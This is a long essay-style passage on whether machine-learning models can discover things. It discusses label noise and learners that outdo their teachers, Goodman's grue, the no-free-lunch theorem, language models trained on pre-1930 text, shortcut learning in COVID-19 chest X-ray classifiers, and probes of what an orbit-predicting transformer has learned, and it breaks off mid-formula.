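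The hormone explanation was still only a hypothesis in March 2026. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026), in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, found that women with high blood pressure or diabetes had more feminine retinas than other women. They had expected the reverse, because female hormones are thought to protect against both conditions. They then found that the link held only in women aged 50 and over, and proposed that hormones had protected these women until menopause. Because they adjusted the explanation after seeing the data, it needs testing on new data. When they analysed all the factors together, only sex was related to the score. They also describe the features behind the AI's classifications as still elusive.

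If discovery means finding a mechanism, nobody has made this discovery yet. Those who think discovery requires a grasp of reasons can accept that researchers have discovered the darker area around the disc, since people can say what supports that finding and what would count against it. But they can also fairly say that a network with an AUC of 0.97 has brought science no closer to the cause than the measurements have.

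### A case with known answers

Sex was convenient to study because most collections of medical images record it, and men and women appear in similar numbers. The classes were already familiar, so the networks did not discover a new kind of eye or person. Anyone with the patient's record could check a prediction. Korot and colleagues emphasise that identifying sex from a photograph has no clinical use in itself.

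Confounding, in which a network predicts the label from something else correlated with it, was still a danger. If more of the men than the women in a collection had a certain eye disease, a network could learn to detect the disease instead of the sex. Delavari and colleagues therefore used only healthy eyes. Researchers have since trained networks on eyes damaged by diabetes to learn whether the disease looks different in men and women. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025) reports that these networks can also tell the sexes apart.

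The danger is greater when the label is something doctors want to predict. Poplin and colleagues also trained a network to predict who would have a heart attack or other major cardiac event within five years, and it had an AUC of 0.70. Age, blood pressure, weight, sex and smoking together gave 0.72, and adding the network's prediction raised this only to 0.73. Since their other networks could estimate several of those factors from the same photographs, this one may have made its predictions mostly by detecting age, sex and smoking.

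## Whether learning from labelled data makes the difference

The retinal networks learned from thousands of photographs labelled with each person's sex, whereas Bell Burnell had no charts labelled "pulsar" to learn from. People who doubt that models can discover anything often appeal to this contrast, but for several different reasons. They worry that people supply the labels, that examples alone never determine what a class is, that old data contain old mistakes, and that a model has to work with whatever data people give it. Human learners face all these problems too, so the contrast supports the doubt only if some of them affect models differently.

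### Can a learner outdo its teachers?

It seems that a model can be no more accurate than the people who labelled its training data. If radiologists mislabelled 30% of a model's training images, the model should learn to make the same mistakes.

Suppose, however, that three radiologists label every image, that each is right 70% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

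0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

Suppose three radiologists are each right 70% of the time and make their errors independently. A learner that reproduced their majority label would be right 78.4% of the time, which is better than any one of them. With 11 such radiologists, the figure would be about 92%. But if they are all wrong about the same images, the majority is right only 70% of the time, and the learner is no more accurate than a single radiologist.

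Even if only one radiologist labels each image, about 70% of the labels in a batch of very similar images will be right. A model that gives all those images the most common label will correct many of the radiologists' mistakes, without anyone having to count votes.

Chess provides a test because players have ratings. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict the next character in written records of online games. The networks received only these records, without the board, the rules or the players' ratings. One network learned only from players rated 1000 or below and another only from players rated 1300 or below, yet both reached a rating of about 1500.

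They did so only when the researchers changed how the networks picked their moves. A network like this gives each possible move a probability p and then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature, τ, adjusts them:

new probability = p^(1/τ) ÷ (the sum of p^(1/τ) over all moves)

Suppose that in some position half the players made a good move, 30% made one blunder and 20% made another. At a temperature of 1, the network makes the good move half the time. At 0.1, it makes the good move 99% of the time, so it almost always follows the most popular choice. Zhang and colleagues proved that, when all the teachers label the same kinds of cases, a perfect imitator at a temperature of 1 can't beat the best of them. Their chess networks did best at 0.001. Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions, which fits the idea that weak players often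 play reasonably until they make one bad mistake, and that they don't all make it in the same place.

A third network, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did no better than those players. Zhang and colleagues attributed this to a lack of diversity in its data.

Voting can help even when most teachers are usually wrong. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a world of people and places, and simulated 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts about it. A language model trained on what the experts wrote got more than 80% of the facts right. For any given fact, about 20 experts gave the right answer, while the other 80 split their votes among many wrong ones.

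Abreu and colleagues point out that people often share misconceptions, and therefore describe two other ways a learner can do better than its teachers. First, if people write mostly about what they know, the best-informed will have written most of the text on each topic. Second, a learner can combine facts from different teachers. If one expert knows which town a woman was born in and another knows which country the town is in, a learner taught by both could work out her country of birth, though neither expert could alone.

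Models do not always become more accurate than the source of their labels. *Distilling Directional Verification* (2026) reports on student models trained on sets of labels that differed in accuracy. Each student reproduced the label it had been taught for over 97% of queries, so students with worse labels were less accurate. *Report-Derived Labels, an Image Teacher and the Gap to Expert Labels* (2026) describes a student model for knee scans that learned partly from a teacher model's predictions. On the 58 scans that experts had labelled, the student's AUC was 0.019 lower than the teacher's.

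The same is true of human pupils. A junior doctor who trains under one consultant may pick up his mistakes along with his skill, but training under three who make different mistakes can make the doctor better than any of them.

Labels can be recorded facts rather than opinions. The retinal networks' labels for sex came from people's records. Ophthalmologists had never learned to tell sex from a retinal photograph, so the networks can't have learned it from them. A biopsy result is a similar kind of label, since people have to perform the biopsy but don't need to know how to predict its result from a photograph.

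A learner that outdoes its teachers may still be marked wrong, because people also write the answers to the tests. According to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026), researchers at Yale and elsewhere reviewed 250 AI answers that had been marked wrong on physics tests and found that only 12 were real physics errors. Many of the questions had mistakes, ambiguous definitions or wrong reference answers. Some leading models had scored as low as 30%, and after the researchers corrected the tests, scores rose to as high as 94%.

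### Green, grue and the ugly duckling

A more philosophical worry is that no finite set of examples determines which class they are examples of. In 1955, the American philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this with an invented word, "grue". An object is grue if it is green and first examined before a chosen future date, such as 1 January 2030, or if it is blue and not examined before then.

Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "all emeralds are green". But the two claims conflict for every emerald first examined in 2030 or later.

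Goodman answered the natural objection that "grue" is a cheat because its definition mentions a date. He argued that whether a word's definition needs a date depends on which words one starts with. "Bleen" means blue if examined before 2030 and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", since a green thing is grue if examined before 2030 and bleen otherwise.

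A held-out test run before 2030 can't show whether a model has learned "green" or "grue", because a model that had learned "grue" would still get every test case right. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't bound the model's error on emeralds first examined in 2030 or later, because none of them can be among the test cases.

Goodman's own answer was that people extend "green" to new cases because they have often done so before and it has worked. That may well describe what people do, but it doesn't explain why predictions made with the words they happen to use should keep coming true.

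Relying on resemblance runs into the same problem as relying on words, as the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved in the 1960s. Take two swans, A and B, and an ugly duckling, D. There are eight ways to pick a group from these three birds: none, A alone, B alone, D alone, A and B, A and D, B and D, or all three. Treat each group as a property its members share. The two swans share two properties, because both belong to the group of A and B and to the group of all three. A and the duckling also share exactly two, as do B and the duckling. For n birds there are 2ⁿ groups, and every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² of them, however alike or different the birds look.

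So one can't discover which things are alike by counting everything they have in common. Some properties have to matter more than others. Most people would say that having a long neck is a real property and "being A or D" isn't. They may be right, but they didn't learn that from the list of birds.

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem, published in 1996, applies this to prediction. In an example with four photographs, two learners are told that photograph 1 shows a swan and photograph 2 a goose. Photograph 3 looks like 1, and photograph 4 looks like 2. One learner goes by resemblance and predicts "swan, goose" for the last two. The other is contrary and predicts "goose, swan". The table shows how many of these two photographs each learner gets right for every possible pair of correct labels.

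| What photographs 3 and 4 really show | Resemblance learner | Contrary learner |
|---|---|---|
| Swan, swan | 1 | 1 |
| Swan, goose | 2 | 0 |
| Goose, swan | 0 | 2 |
| Goose, goose | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

If all four possibilities are equally likely, predicting by resemblance does no better than doing the opposite. The theorem extends this result to every learner and any number of cases.

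Some learners are still better than others in the real world. The no-free-lunch theorem gives equal weight to every possible way of labelling the cases, and in nearly all of these labellings, how similar two cases are has nothing to do with whether they share a label. In the real world, birds that look alike usually belong to the same species, so a learner that relies on resemblance does well because its inductive bias fits the world. David Hume asked in the eighteenth century what justifies expecting this to continue, and philosophers still disagree about the answer. The problem applies to scientists as much as to models.

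People are born with some of their biases, acquire others in early childhood, and learn still others from teachers, as Johnny did at the zoo. Engineers build some biases into a network. Many image networks, for example, treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears in the picture. Other biases come from the training procedure or from earlier training on other data. Duraisamy (2025), in *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery*, recommends building in laws of physics, such as the conservation of energy, so that a model doesn't use up examples learning them or predict things that can't happen.

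Human biases are arguably better grounded than a model's for recognising faces, snakes or ripe fruit, because ancestors who generalised badly were less likely to leave descendants. This argument is much less convincing for proteins or photographs of the retina, which no ancestor had to classify. In those fields, people and models both have to test whether their biases fit.

### A model trained on the books of 1633

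Majority voting can also make labels less accurate. If three independent labellers are each right only 30% of the time about a yes-or-no question, the majority is right 21.6% of the time, so a learner that follows the majority does worse than each labeller.

Felin and Holweg illustrate this kind of danger with a thought experiment in *Theory Is All You Need*. They imagine a language model trained on everything written up to 1633, the year the Inquisition tried Galileo, and asked whether the Earth goes round the sun. Most of its training text follows Aristotle and Ptolemy, who put a motionless Earth at the centre, and Ptolemy's system predicted the planets' movements remarkably well. Copernicus's book, published in 1543, was a fringe work that the authorities had largely banned. Felin and Holweg conclude that the model would call Galileo's view delusional.

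Felin and Holweg trace this to how such a model arrives at truth, which they call "solely statistical, relying on frequency and probability". The model makes true statements only because people happened to write them more often than false ones. It would also have no way to tell Galileo's apparent delusion from a real one. Tycho Brahe, the most eminent astronomer of the previous generation, had published popular works on astrology, and the model would be more likely to endorse those than Galileo's claims. Felin and Holweg argue that people can form a theory that goes against the available data and then look for new data to test it.

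Most educated people in 1633 would have given the same answer as the model, because they had read the same books. This is a problem for the argument, because something only exceptional scientists like Galileo do can't mark a difference in kind between humans and machines.

Galileo also had evidence that was not in the old books. Through his telescope, he had seen that Venus goes through a full set of phases like the moon's, which can't happen in Ptolemy's system. This didn't settle the matter, because Brahe's system, in which the planets circle the sun while the sun circles a motionless Earth, predicts the same phases. Comparing Galileo with a model that had only the older texts would be unfair, so the model should also get his observations and, on request, others that people could have made at the time.

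Felin and Holweg's claim about frequency is also too strong for present-day models. They wrote that language models can't produce new knowledge except by a random fluke, though they added that they were discussing AI as it then stood. In May 2026, AI refuted a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős that had stood for about 80 years. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese science newspaper article on whether AI can make breakthroughs like Einstein's, quotes the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan, who regards the refutation as a real conceptual advance. He says that the AI introduced some small new abstractions rather than just searching by brute force, but that it was still combining ideas from the mathematical literature. Huygens and Bernoulli also combined existing ideas when they extended Galileo's work on pendulums.

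Mathematics is a favourable case, because a proof is right or wrong whatever most people think. But a model can't prove from axioms that the Earth moves. The thought experiment is therefore still a fair warning about questions on which most writers are wrong and the model has no other evidence.

### Models that have read only old text

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a real version of the test, in which a model is trained on what people knew in 1911 to see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

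Asking an ordinary model to forget everything after 1911 isn't enough. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge, especially knowledge connected to the question only through cause and effect. Several teams have therefore trained models from scratch on old text.

张 describes a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. Hla gave it descriptions of physical phenomena such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Einstein explained this effect in 1905 by supposing that light comes in separate packets. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is strikingly close to Einstein's idea. But nothing came of it, and in most cases the model failed, producing plausible sentences in the style of old physics books.

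The near miss is hard to interpret because the training data may have included some later text. The model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* says that the standard version of the pre-1900 model includes some data from after 1900, and describes a cleaner version.

Other teams have also had trouble keeping later text out of their training data. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a much larger model whose training text was meant to stop at the end of 1930. Its output still includes Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Later text can get in because old books often have modern introductions or wrong dates in the catalogue. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) mentions a model trained on texts from nineteenth-century London that still produces the phrase "Digitized by Google".

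The cut-off dates do make some difference. Levine and colleagues gave their model short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events and measured how improbable each description was according to the model. Descriptions of events after 1930 were more improbable, particularly those of events in the 1950s and 1960s. Luo and colleagues saw a similar rise in models with other cut-off dates, whereas a modern model's figures stayed fairly flat.

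A more interesting test for the argument about past belief is whether the 1930 model could learn something that did not exist in 1930. Levine and colleagues showed it a few short Python programs and asked it to write another, giving it 100 attempts at each problem. It solved a few. In one case, it had seen a function that encoded a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoding function by copying the example and changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests some understanding of inverse functions. The result is modest, because all the model's correct programs were either a single simple line or a small change to an example. But the model can't have found the answer by repeating what most people believed in 1930, because Python did not exist then.

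The failures to rediscover modern physics are little evidence that old text held these models back, because the models are weak in general. Luo and colleagues tested several of them on multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, most with four options. On the harder set, the pre-1900 model got 23.9% right, no better than guessing. Their own 1913 model got 27.9% and the 1930 model 35.6%, compared with 51.6% for a small modern model. Some of the gap comes from the questions' modern wording and subject matter, and some from the poor quality of the training text, which software has to read from scans of old pages. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on raw scans learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on copies that people had typed out.

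Zahavy (2026) gives a reason to expect even a strong model to fail. In *LLMs can't jump*, he grants that language models are good at deduction, which draws out the consequences of a rule, and induction, which finds a rule in many cases, but argues that they can't do abduction, which proposes a new explanation. His example is general relativity. In 1915 there were too few relevant observations for anyone to extract the theory from data, so Einstein had to make what he called a jump to new axioms.

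Zahavy may be right that the data were too scarce for induction. But his conclusion concerns how one extraordinary theory came about, and most scientists never make such a jump. He also doesn't think machines are inherently incapable of it. He proposes giving a model a simulated physical world to experiment in, which would change the data it learns from.

### Who chooses the data?

Perhaps the important difference is that scientists can collect the data they need. Buccella writes that AI models don't learn directly from the world and "have to be 'told' what the world is like" by the people who design them. Those people assemble the training and testing data, and so decide what information about the world the models receive. On her view, even AlphaFold only helps people to analyse data they already have.

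Her description of how models get their data is accurate for most trained classifiers. In both the plankton and aftershock cases, for example, researchers had decided what was worth measuring before training began.

Andrews (2024), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, uses facts of this kind to attack a different view, held by many scientists and some philosophers, that machine learning does without theory. Srećković, Berber and Filipović call it "theory-agnostic", for example, and Florian Boge says that deep learning starts from a conception of the data, whereas a computer simulation starts from a conception of the thing it simulates. Andrews separates two claims that such writers make: that machine learning is fundamentally different from older methods because it is free of theory, and that it will therefore transform science.

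Andrews rejects both claims and traces them to an ideal of objectivity, going back to Francis Bacon, according to which theory contaminates science and scientists should keep it to a minimum. Andrews argues that machine learning is new in how easily people can misuse it and how few standards there are to stop them. Admirers describe feeding data into a network without asking where they came from as normal practice. Critics who worry about this practice often share the admirers' mistaken assumption that the method has no theory in it.

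The results about grue and the ugly duckling support Andrews on the main point, since no learner can learn anything without assumptions. Theory goes into a model's data and design, so it is wrong to say that a model merely finds patterns while a scientist has a theory. Buccella could reply that people put the theory there, which is her point. But scientists also get most of their theories from other people. A graduate student, for example, joins a laboratory where someone else has chosen the problem, bought the instruments and decided what to measure.

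The student can change something and see what happens. Suppose that storms come on 80% of days when the barometer is low and 5% of other days, and that the barometer is low on one day in five. Storms then come on 20% of all days (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05). Someone with only these records could predict storms well but could not tell whether low readings cause them, because the records could look the same if they did. If the student pushes the needle down on randomly chosen days, storms will still follow on 20% of them, and she will know that the reading isn't the cause.

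Duraisamy's central argument against relying on larger models and more data is that scientific discovery depends on knowing what happens when someone deliberately disturbs a system. He argues that nobody can learn this by passively observing a fixed set of data.

This is right about records of passive observation, but a fixed set of data can also include the results of experiments, such as those published in journals. A model trained on a report of someone forcing a barometer needle down has the same evidence as a person who has read the report, and people learn nearly everything they know about causes secondhand. Scientists in some fields can also rarely intervene in what they study. Astronomers can't move a star to see what happens. Bell Burnell could choose where to point the telescope and when to take more data, but she couldn't do anything to the pulsar.

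Even choosing which examples to look at gives a learner a great advantage. Suppose that swans and geese differ only in neck length, on a scale from 0 to 10, and that a learner wants to find the boundary between them to within 0.01. If it can ask whether a bird with any given neck length is a swan or a goose, it can start at 5, then try 2.5 or 7.5, halving the uncertain range each time. Ten questions are enough, because 10 ÷ 2¹⁰ is about 0.01. If birds turn up at random instead, the nearest ones on either side of the boundary will be about 20/n apart after n birds, so the learner will need around 2,000 birds.

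Choosing which examples to learn from helps people and programs alike. The participants in the experiments on rocks and the Lauz had to take examples as they came, which put them at the same disadvantage as a program trained that way. If models differ from scientists only because they learn from passive data, people can remove the difference by letting the models choose their examples.

### Machines that choose their own experiments

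In 2009, Ross King and colleagues described a laboratory robot called Adam. It formed hypotheses about which yeast genes are responsible for certain enzymes, chose experiments to test them, and grew the yeast. The researchers later confirmed its conclusions by hand.

In physics, machines have designed experiments that nobody had thought of. Physics World reports that in 2016 Mario Krenn's group used automated search to find new arrangements of optical equipment that would put light into complicated quantum states. Later programs have revealed physical mechanisms that researchers had not recognised. More recently, members of the group trained a language model on pairs of quantum states and experimental designs. Given a target state, the model writes a program that describes how to build an experiment to produce it.

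Unlike the optics programs, Adam learned in a limited sense from the world and not only from its designers, which matters for Buccella's objection. A program that searches for an optical design can calculate from quantum theory what each arrangement would do, so the search wouldn't reveal an error in the theory. Adam's hypotheses could fail because the yeast didn't grow as expected, and no one had to supply the answer in advance.

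People still chose Adam's subject and built its laboratory. Duraisamy thinks such systems should always include human judgement, because experimental results are often ambiguous. That is a good reason to have more than one judge, but it doesn't show that one of them has to be human, since people find ambiguous results no easier to interpret than machines do.

张 makes a more limited claim, that machines are bad at deciding which questions deserve years of effort, and contrasts them with Max Planck. Planck had a formula that fitted the measurements of heat radiation well, but he was not satisfied until he could explain it, and his explanation began quantum theory. The article's evidence about machines is a model of planetary orbits that failed to find a single law of gravity. Because that failure concerns finding laws, it is weak evidence about how well machines choose questions.

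### What a child hears and what a model reads

Felin and Holweg also compare how much data people and models learn from. A child hears roughly 20,000 words a day, or 36.5 million words in the first five years. The largest language models of early 2024 had trained on about 13 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A child would need about 1.8 million years to hear that many at the same daily rate.

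Children also hear mostly casual, repetitive speech, while a model learns mainly from edited writing. The model seems to have the easier task on both counts, yet the child still becomes fluent. Felin and Holweg infer that she must be doing something other than extracting statistics from what she hears.

The historical models make the gap look just as large. The 1913 model trained on 54 billion tokens of text, over 700 times as many as the words a child hears by the age of ten, and still did little better than chance on the harder science questions for schoolchildren. (The child does have the benefit of science lessons from her own century.)

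But words are only part of what a child learns from. If she is awake for 12 hours a day, she has nearly 22,000 hours of sight, sound and touch in her first five years. When someone says "ball", there is often a ball in front of her. She can also pick it up, drop it and see what it does, so her own choices produce much of her data.

In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues tested how much a network could learn from a small part of this. They trained it only on 61 hours of video from a camera on one child's head and what people were saying at the time. The network could then match a word to the right one of four pictures about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It had far less language than a child hears in a year, and it couldn't move, point or ask questions. The result shows that a network can learn the names of some everyday things without trillions of words, but it doesn't show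 that children learn in the same way.

The comparison also leaves out what a child has at birth. The arguments about inductive bias imply that a learner that generalises well from few examples must already be biased towards the right generalisations, and evolution shaped animal nervous systems over hundreds of millions of years. Models start with much less of this useful bias and have to learn more of it from their data, and nobody knows how many words of training text would be equivalent to what a child inherits.

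## Whether a classifier has found real structure or a substitute

What a classifier learns depends on its biases as well as its data, so two classifiers with the same test score may have learned quite different things. One network might recognise a disease in chest X-rays, while another recognises the lettering that a particular hospital puts on them. The lettering is also real, and it may predict the disease very well within that hospital's records, even though it is natural to call it only a substitute.

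### Patterns that shorten a description

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) offers one test of whether a pattern is real. A pattern passes if it allows a shorter description of the data than listing them. Dennett illustrated this with six pictures of 900 dots each. A program printed the same black bars in all six, then added random errors that affected 1% of the dots in the clearest picture and 50% in the worst, where nobody can see the bars.

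The arithmetic is simpler with 1,000 dots. Listing them takes 1,000 bits, one to say whether each dot is black or white. The rule "ten black, ten white, and so on" takes far fewer, but one must also say which dots break it. If a share p of the dots are exceptions, scattered at random, specifying them takes about

1,000 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] bits.

| Exceptions | Bits needed to specify them |
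|---|---|
| 1% | 81 |
| 10% | 469 |
| 25% | 811 |
| 50% | 1,000 |

At 50%, recording the exceptions alone takes as many bits as the full list, so the rule saves nothing. Listing each exception by its position would take about 10 bits per exception, so that method would save nothing even at 10%. Dennett requires only that a shorter description exist, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

Labels can take the place of dots. Suppose that half of 1,000 moles are suspicious and that a classifier labels 99% of them correctly. Anyone who has the classifier and the photographs needs only about 81 more bits to reconstruct all the labels.

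However, the classifier also takes up space. A network with a million connection strengths, stored at 16 bits each, takes 16 million bits. If it is wrong about 5% of moles, it saves about 0.71 bits per mole, so it would have to classify more than 22 million moles before it shortened the description. Engineers can often compress networks, which would reduce this number, but it would be odd to say that the pattern became real only once the network had classified enough moles. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues more generally that the practice of data science undermines the usual justification for Dennett's view.

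Dennett's other, more practical test is whether someone could get rich by betting on the pattern. He remarks that nobody has got rich from astrology except by selling it to others. McAllister therefore credits him with two criteria, economy of description and projectability. A pattern is projectable if it continues to hold in new data, and a held-out test measures this, at least for new cases from the same source.

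More than one pattern in the same data can count as real. In Dennett's example, Jones and Brown bet on the next dot in a series. Jones relies on the bars and expects to be wrong about a third of the time. Brown has found a complicated pattern in what Jones treats as noise, and is wrong only 5% of the time. For 1,000 dots, listing Jones's exceptions takes about 915 bits and listing Brown's takes about 286, so Brown's rule could be some 600 bits longer and still give a shorter description overall. If Brown calls Jones's pattern a mere appearance, Jones can answer that he is getting rich too, with much less work. Dennett thinks both patterns are real, and that choosing between them can depend on how much harm mistakes do and how much effort one can put in.

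By Dennett's tests, the hospital's lettering is as real a pattern as the disease. The tests can rule out patterns that don't exist, but a doctor also needs to know whether a pattern comes from the patients' lungs or the hospital's practices.

### Side markers and chest drains

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the available data but fails when conditions change. A well-known medical example comes from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when several teams reported that their networks could detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way to find out what such networks learn (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2021).

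The 408 X-rays of people with COVID-19 came from journal articles and websites, while the 112,120 X-rays of people without it came from one American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label perfectly. Joseph Janizek told the Allen School (2021), where he was a doctoral student, that this lets a system "just learn to recognize datasets" without learning anything about the disease.

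The networks did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals. To see what the networks had relied on, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the small markers that show which side of the body is which between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The model's odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the X-ray without the disease and fell by a factor of nearly 300 for the other. Very few random patches of the same size had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture also raised the odds, because people in the COVID-19 images tended to be positioned that way.

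The networks may also have learned something about the disease. When DeGrave and colleagues trained another kind of network to make healthy X-rays look like COVID-19 ones, it clouded the lungs as well as changing the markers. But they concluded that only a minority of their classifiers' performance came from signs of disease.

Taking all the images from one Spanish region did not solve the problem, since networks trained on those did badly on the American data. Even a good score at a new hospital may not mean that a network detects the disease. If more men than women have the disease at both hospitals, a network that detects sex will do better than chance at both. Choosing images carefully does seem to help, however. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the label in COVIDx, a public collection assembled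 by computer scientists. Three collections curated by medical professionals had no such differences.

More recent models also seem to take shortcuts, though the evidence varies in strength. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to add one disease at a time to normal chest X-rays, then tested four existing models on the edited images. Adding one disease changed every model's predictions for the others. Adding a lung mass, for example, raised one model's scores for all the other diseases by 20 to 58 percentiles. Some of these changes may have been correct, because the generator often enlarged the heart when it was meant to add only a different disease.

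To remove the shortcuts, Cooke and colleagues then trained a model on both real and edited images. This reduced the problem and made the model more accurate on most of the diseases they tested. But the new model tended to miss a second disease when one was already present, apparently because it had learned a new shortcut from the edited images, each of which had only one added disease.

Chest drains are another common shortcut. Doctors use them to treat a collapsed lung, so a network that detects drains will find patients whom doctors have already diagnosed. One earlier network had an AUC of 0.940 for collapsed lungs when there was a drain and 0.770 when there wasn't. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, found a much smaller gap, 0.840 with a drain and 0.812 without, for a model trained on both X-rays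 and medical reports. They see signs of shortcuts in how the model's confidence changes from layer to layer, but they urge caution because the data are poor. They inspected five images labelled as having no drain and found a drain in three, and another image labelled with lung diseases was an X-ray of a skull.

A misleading cue in the data does not prove that a model has taken a shortcut. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that the model may not use the cue. Being able to identify an image's hospital from the model's internal activity is not proof either. The review describes how a researcher removed most of this information from a model of tissue slides. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for identifying disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961, so the model had hardly relied on the hospital information to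 identify disease. Swapping the side markers provides better evidence because it shows how changing the cue affects the model's classification.

### The prism in Blondlot's laboratory

The same kind of test once exposed a mistake by human observers. In 1903 René Blondlot, a respected French physicist, announced a new radiation that he called N-rays. He looked for them in a darkened room by watching for a small spark or a glowing screen to brighten slightly. Dozens of other scientists soon reported seeing the effect, although many physicists outside France could not see it.

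Blondlot believed that an aluminium prism spread N-rays out as a glass prism spreads light, and he measured where each part of the spectrum fell. The American physicist Robert Wood visited his laboratory in 1904 and secretly removed the prism in the dark. There should then have been no spectrum, but the observer kept reporting bright spots in the same places, so the readings can't have depended on the prism. Most physicists concluded that N-rays did not exist.

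The observers were sincere, and they reported bright spots in consistent places, so one could describe their readings in far fewer bits than a full list would take. The readings passed Dennett's first test because they contained a real pattern. That pattern probably came from the observers' expectations, which influenced where they looked and what they saw.

N-rays are only partly comparable to the COVID-19 networks, which responded to markers that were actually in the images. But in both cases people found a consistent pattern and were wrong about its source, and more readings of the same kind would not have corrected them. Explanations wouldn't have helped much either, since Blondlot's observers would have sincerely said they saw a brighter spot.

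### Features that people cannot see

Some patterns are invisible to people but still help predict the right label. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues studied a well-known weakness of image classifiers. A change too small for people to notice can make a network confidently label a photograph of a cat as a deer. Ilyas and colleagues suspected that the change contained something the network had correctly learned to associate with deer, whereas many researchers had treated the error as a malfunction.

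They tested this with small photographs in ten classes:

1. They altered every training photograph until a network put it in the next class on the list. Birds became "cats" to the network and cats became "deer", though people would still have seen birds and cats.
2. They gave each altered photograph the network's new label, so that the whole collection looked mislabelled to a person.
3. They trained a new network on these photographs alone.
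4. They tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

The new network classified about 44% of images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. If it had learned what people see in the training photographs, it would have labeled every cat a deer and scored close to zero. It learned to identify cats from pictures of birds with invisible alterations, and what it learned worked on photographs of real cats. The features therefore pass Dennett's betting test. He had already written that creatures with different senses or interests might notice patterns that people miss.

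In 2020 the philosopher Cameron Buckner asked whether these features are properties of the things in the photographs, which scientists could study, or artefacts of the way networks process images. He compares such artefacts to lens flare, the bright streaks that appear when a camera points towards the sun. The streaks come from the way light passes through the lens, so they are neither part of the scene nor a fault in the camera. Someone who understands lenses can use them to work out where the sun is.

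An artefact can therefore be a real pattern, and even a useful one, as long as people know how it arises. The danger is mistaking it for a property of the object. An astronomer who took lens flare for a new kind of cloud could predict when it would appear but would be wrong about what it was.

Different networks can converge on a shortcut as well as on a real pattern, so their agreement does not show which they have found. Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, suggests that networks of different designs should converge if they are discovering real patterns. But when DeGrave and colleagues tried two simpler models on the COVID-19 images, these lost as much performance at new hospitals as the original networks did, which suggests they had learned shortcuts too. Similarly, many observers independently reported seeing the effects of N-rays, a form of radiation that does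 not exist.

Varying the camera and the processing would give better evidence, since an artefact should change with them. It would also help to test whether the features predict anything about cats besides the label, such as their ancestry or diet, as features that mark out a natural kind should. Until somebody runs these tests, Buckner's question is open for most of the features that networks use.

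### A model that predicts orbits

It is easier to compare what a model has learned with the truth when researchers already know the truth. Planetary orbits are a good case, because science has two famous descriptions of them. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and the planet:

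F = G × m₁m₂ ÷ r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a model that predicts orbits well has learned Newton's law. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals, which gave 20 billion tokens of training data. They then trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position from the earlier ones. On new solar systems its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, meaning its mean squared error was less than one ten-thousandth of the variance in the positions.

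The researchers developed an "inductive bias probe" to find out what the model had learned. According to the no-free-lunch theorem, no learner can generalise well in every possible world, so how a model generalises from a few examples shows what kind of world it suits. A model that had learned Newton's mechanics should readily learn other quantities that depend on masses, positions and velocities.

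The probe is easiest to follow in a simpler case that Vafa and colleagues also tested. A counter starts at the left end of a line of five squares and can move right, move left or stay. The moves "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both leave it on the second square. After training a model to predict legal moves, the researchers proceeded as follows:

1. They assigned each square a 0 or a 1 at random.
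2. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on 100 sequences of moves, each labelled with the 0 or 1 assigned to the square where it ended.
3. They recorded the copy's answers for new sequences.
4. They repeated this with 100 different random assignments.

If the model thinks in terms of squares, two sequences that end on the same square should get the same answer every time. Sequences that end on different squares should often get different answers. The probe measures both:

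respecting the state = P(same answer | same square)

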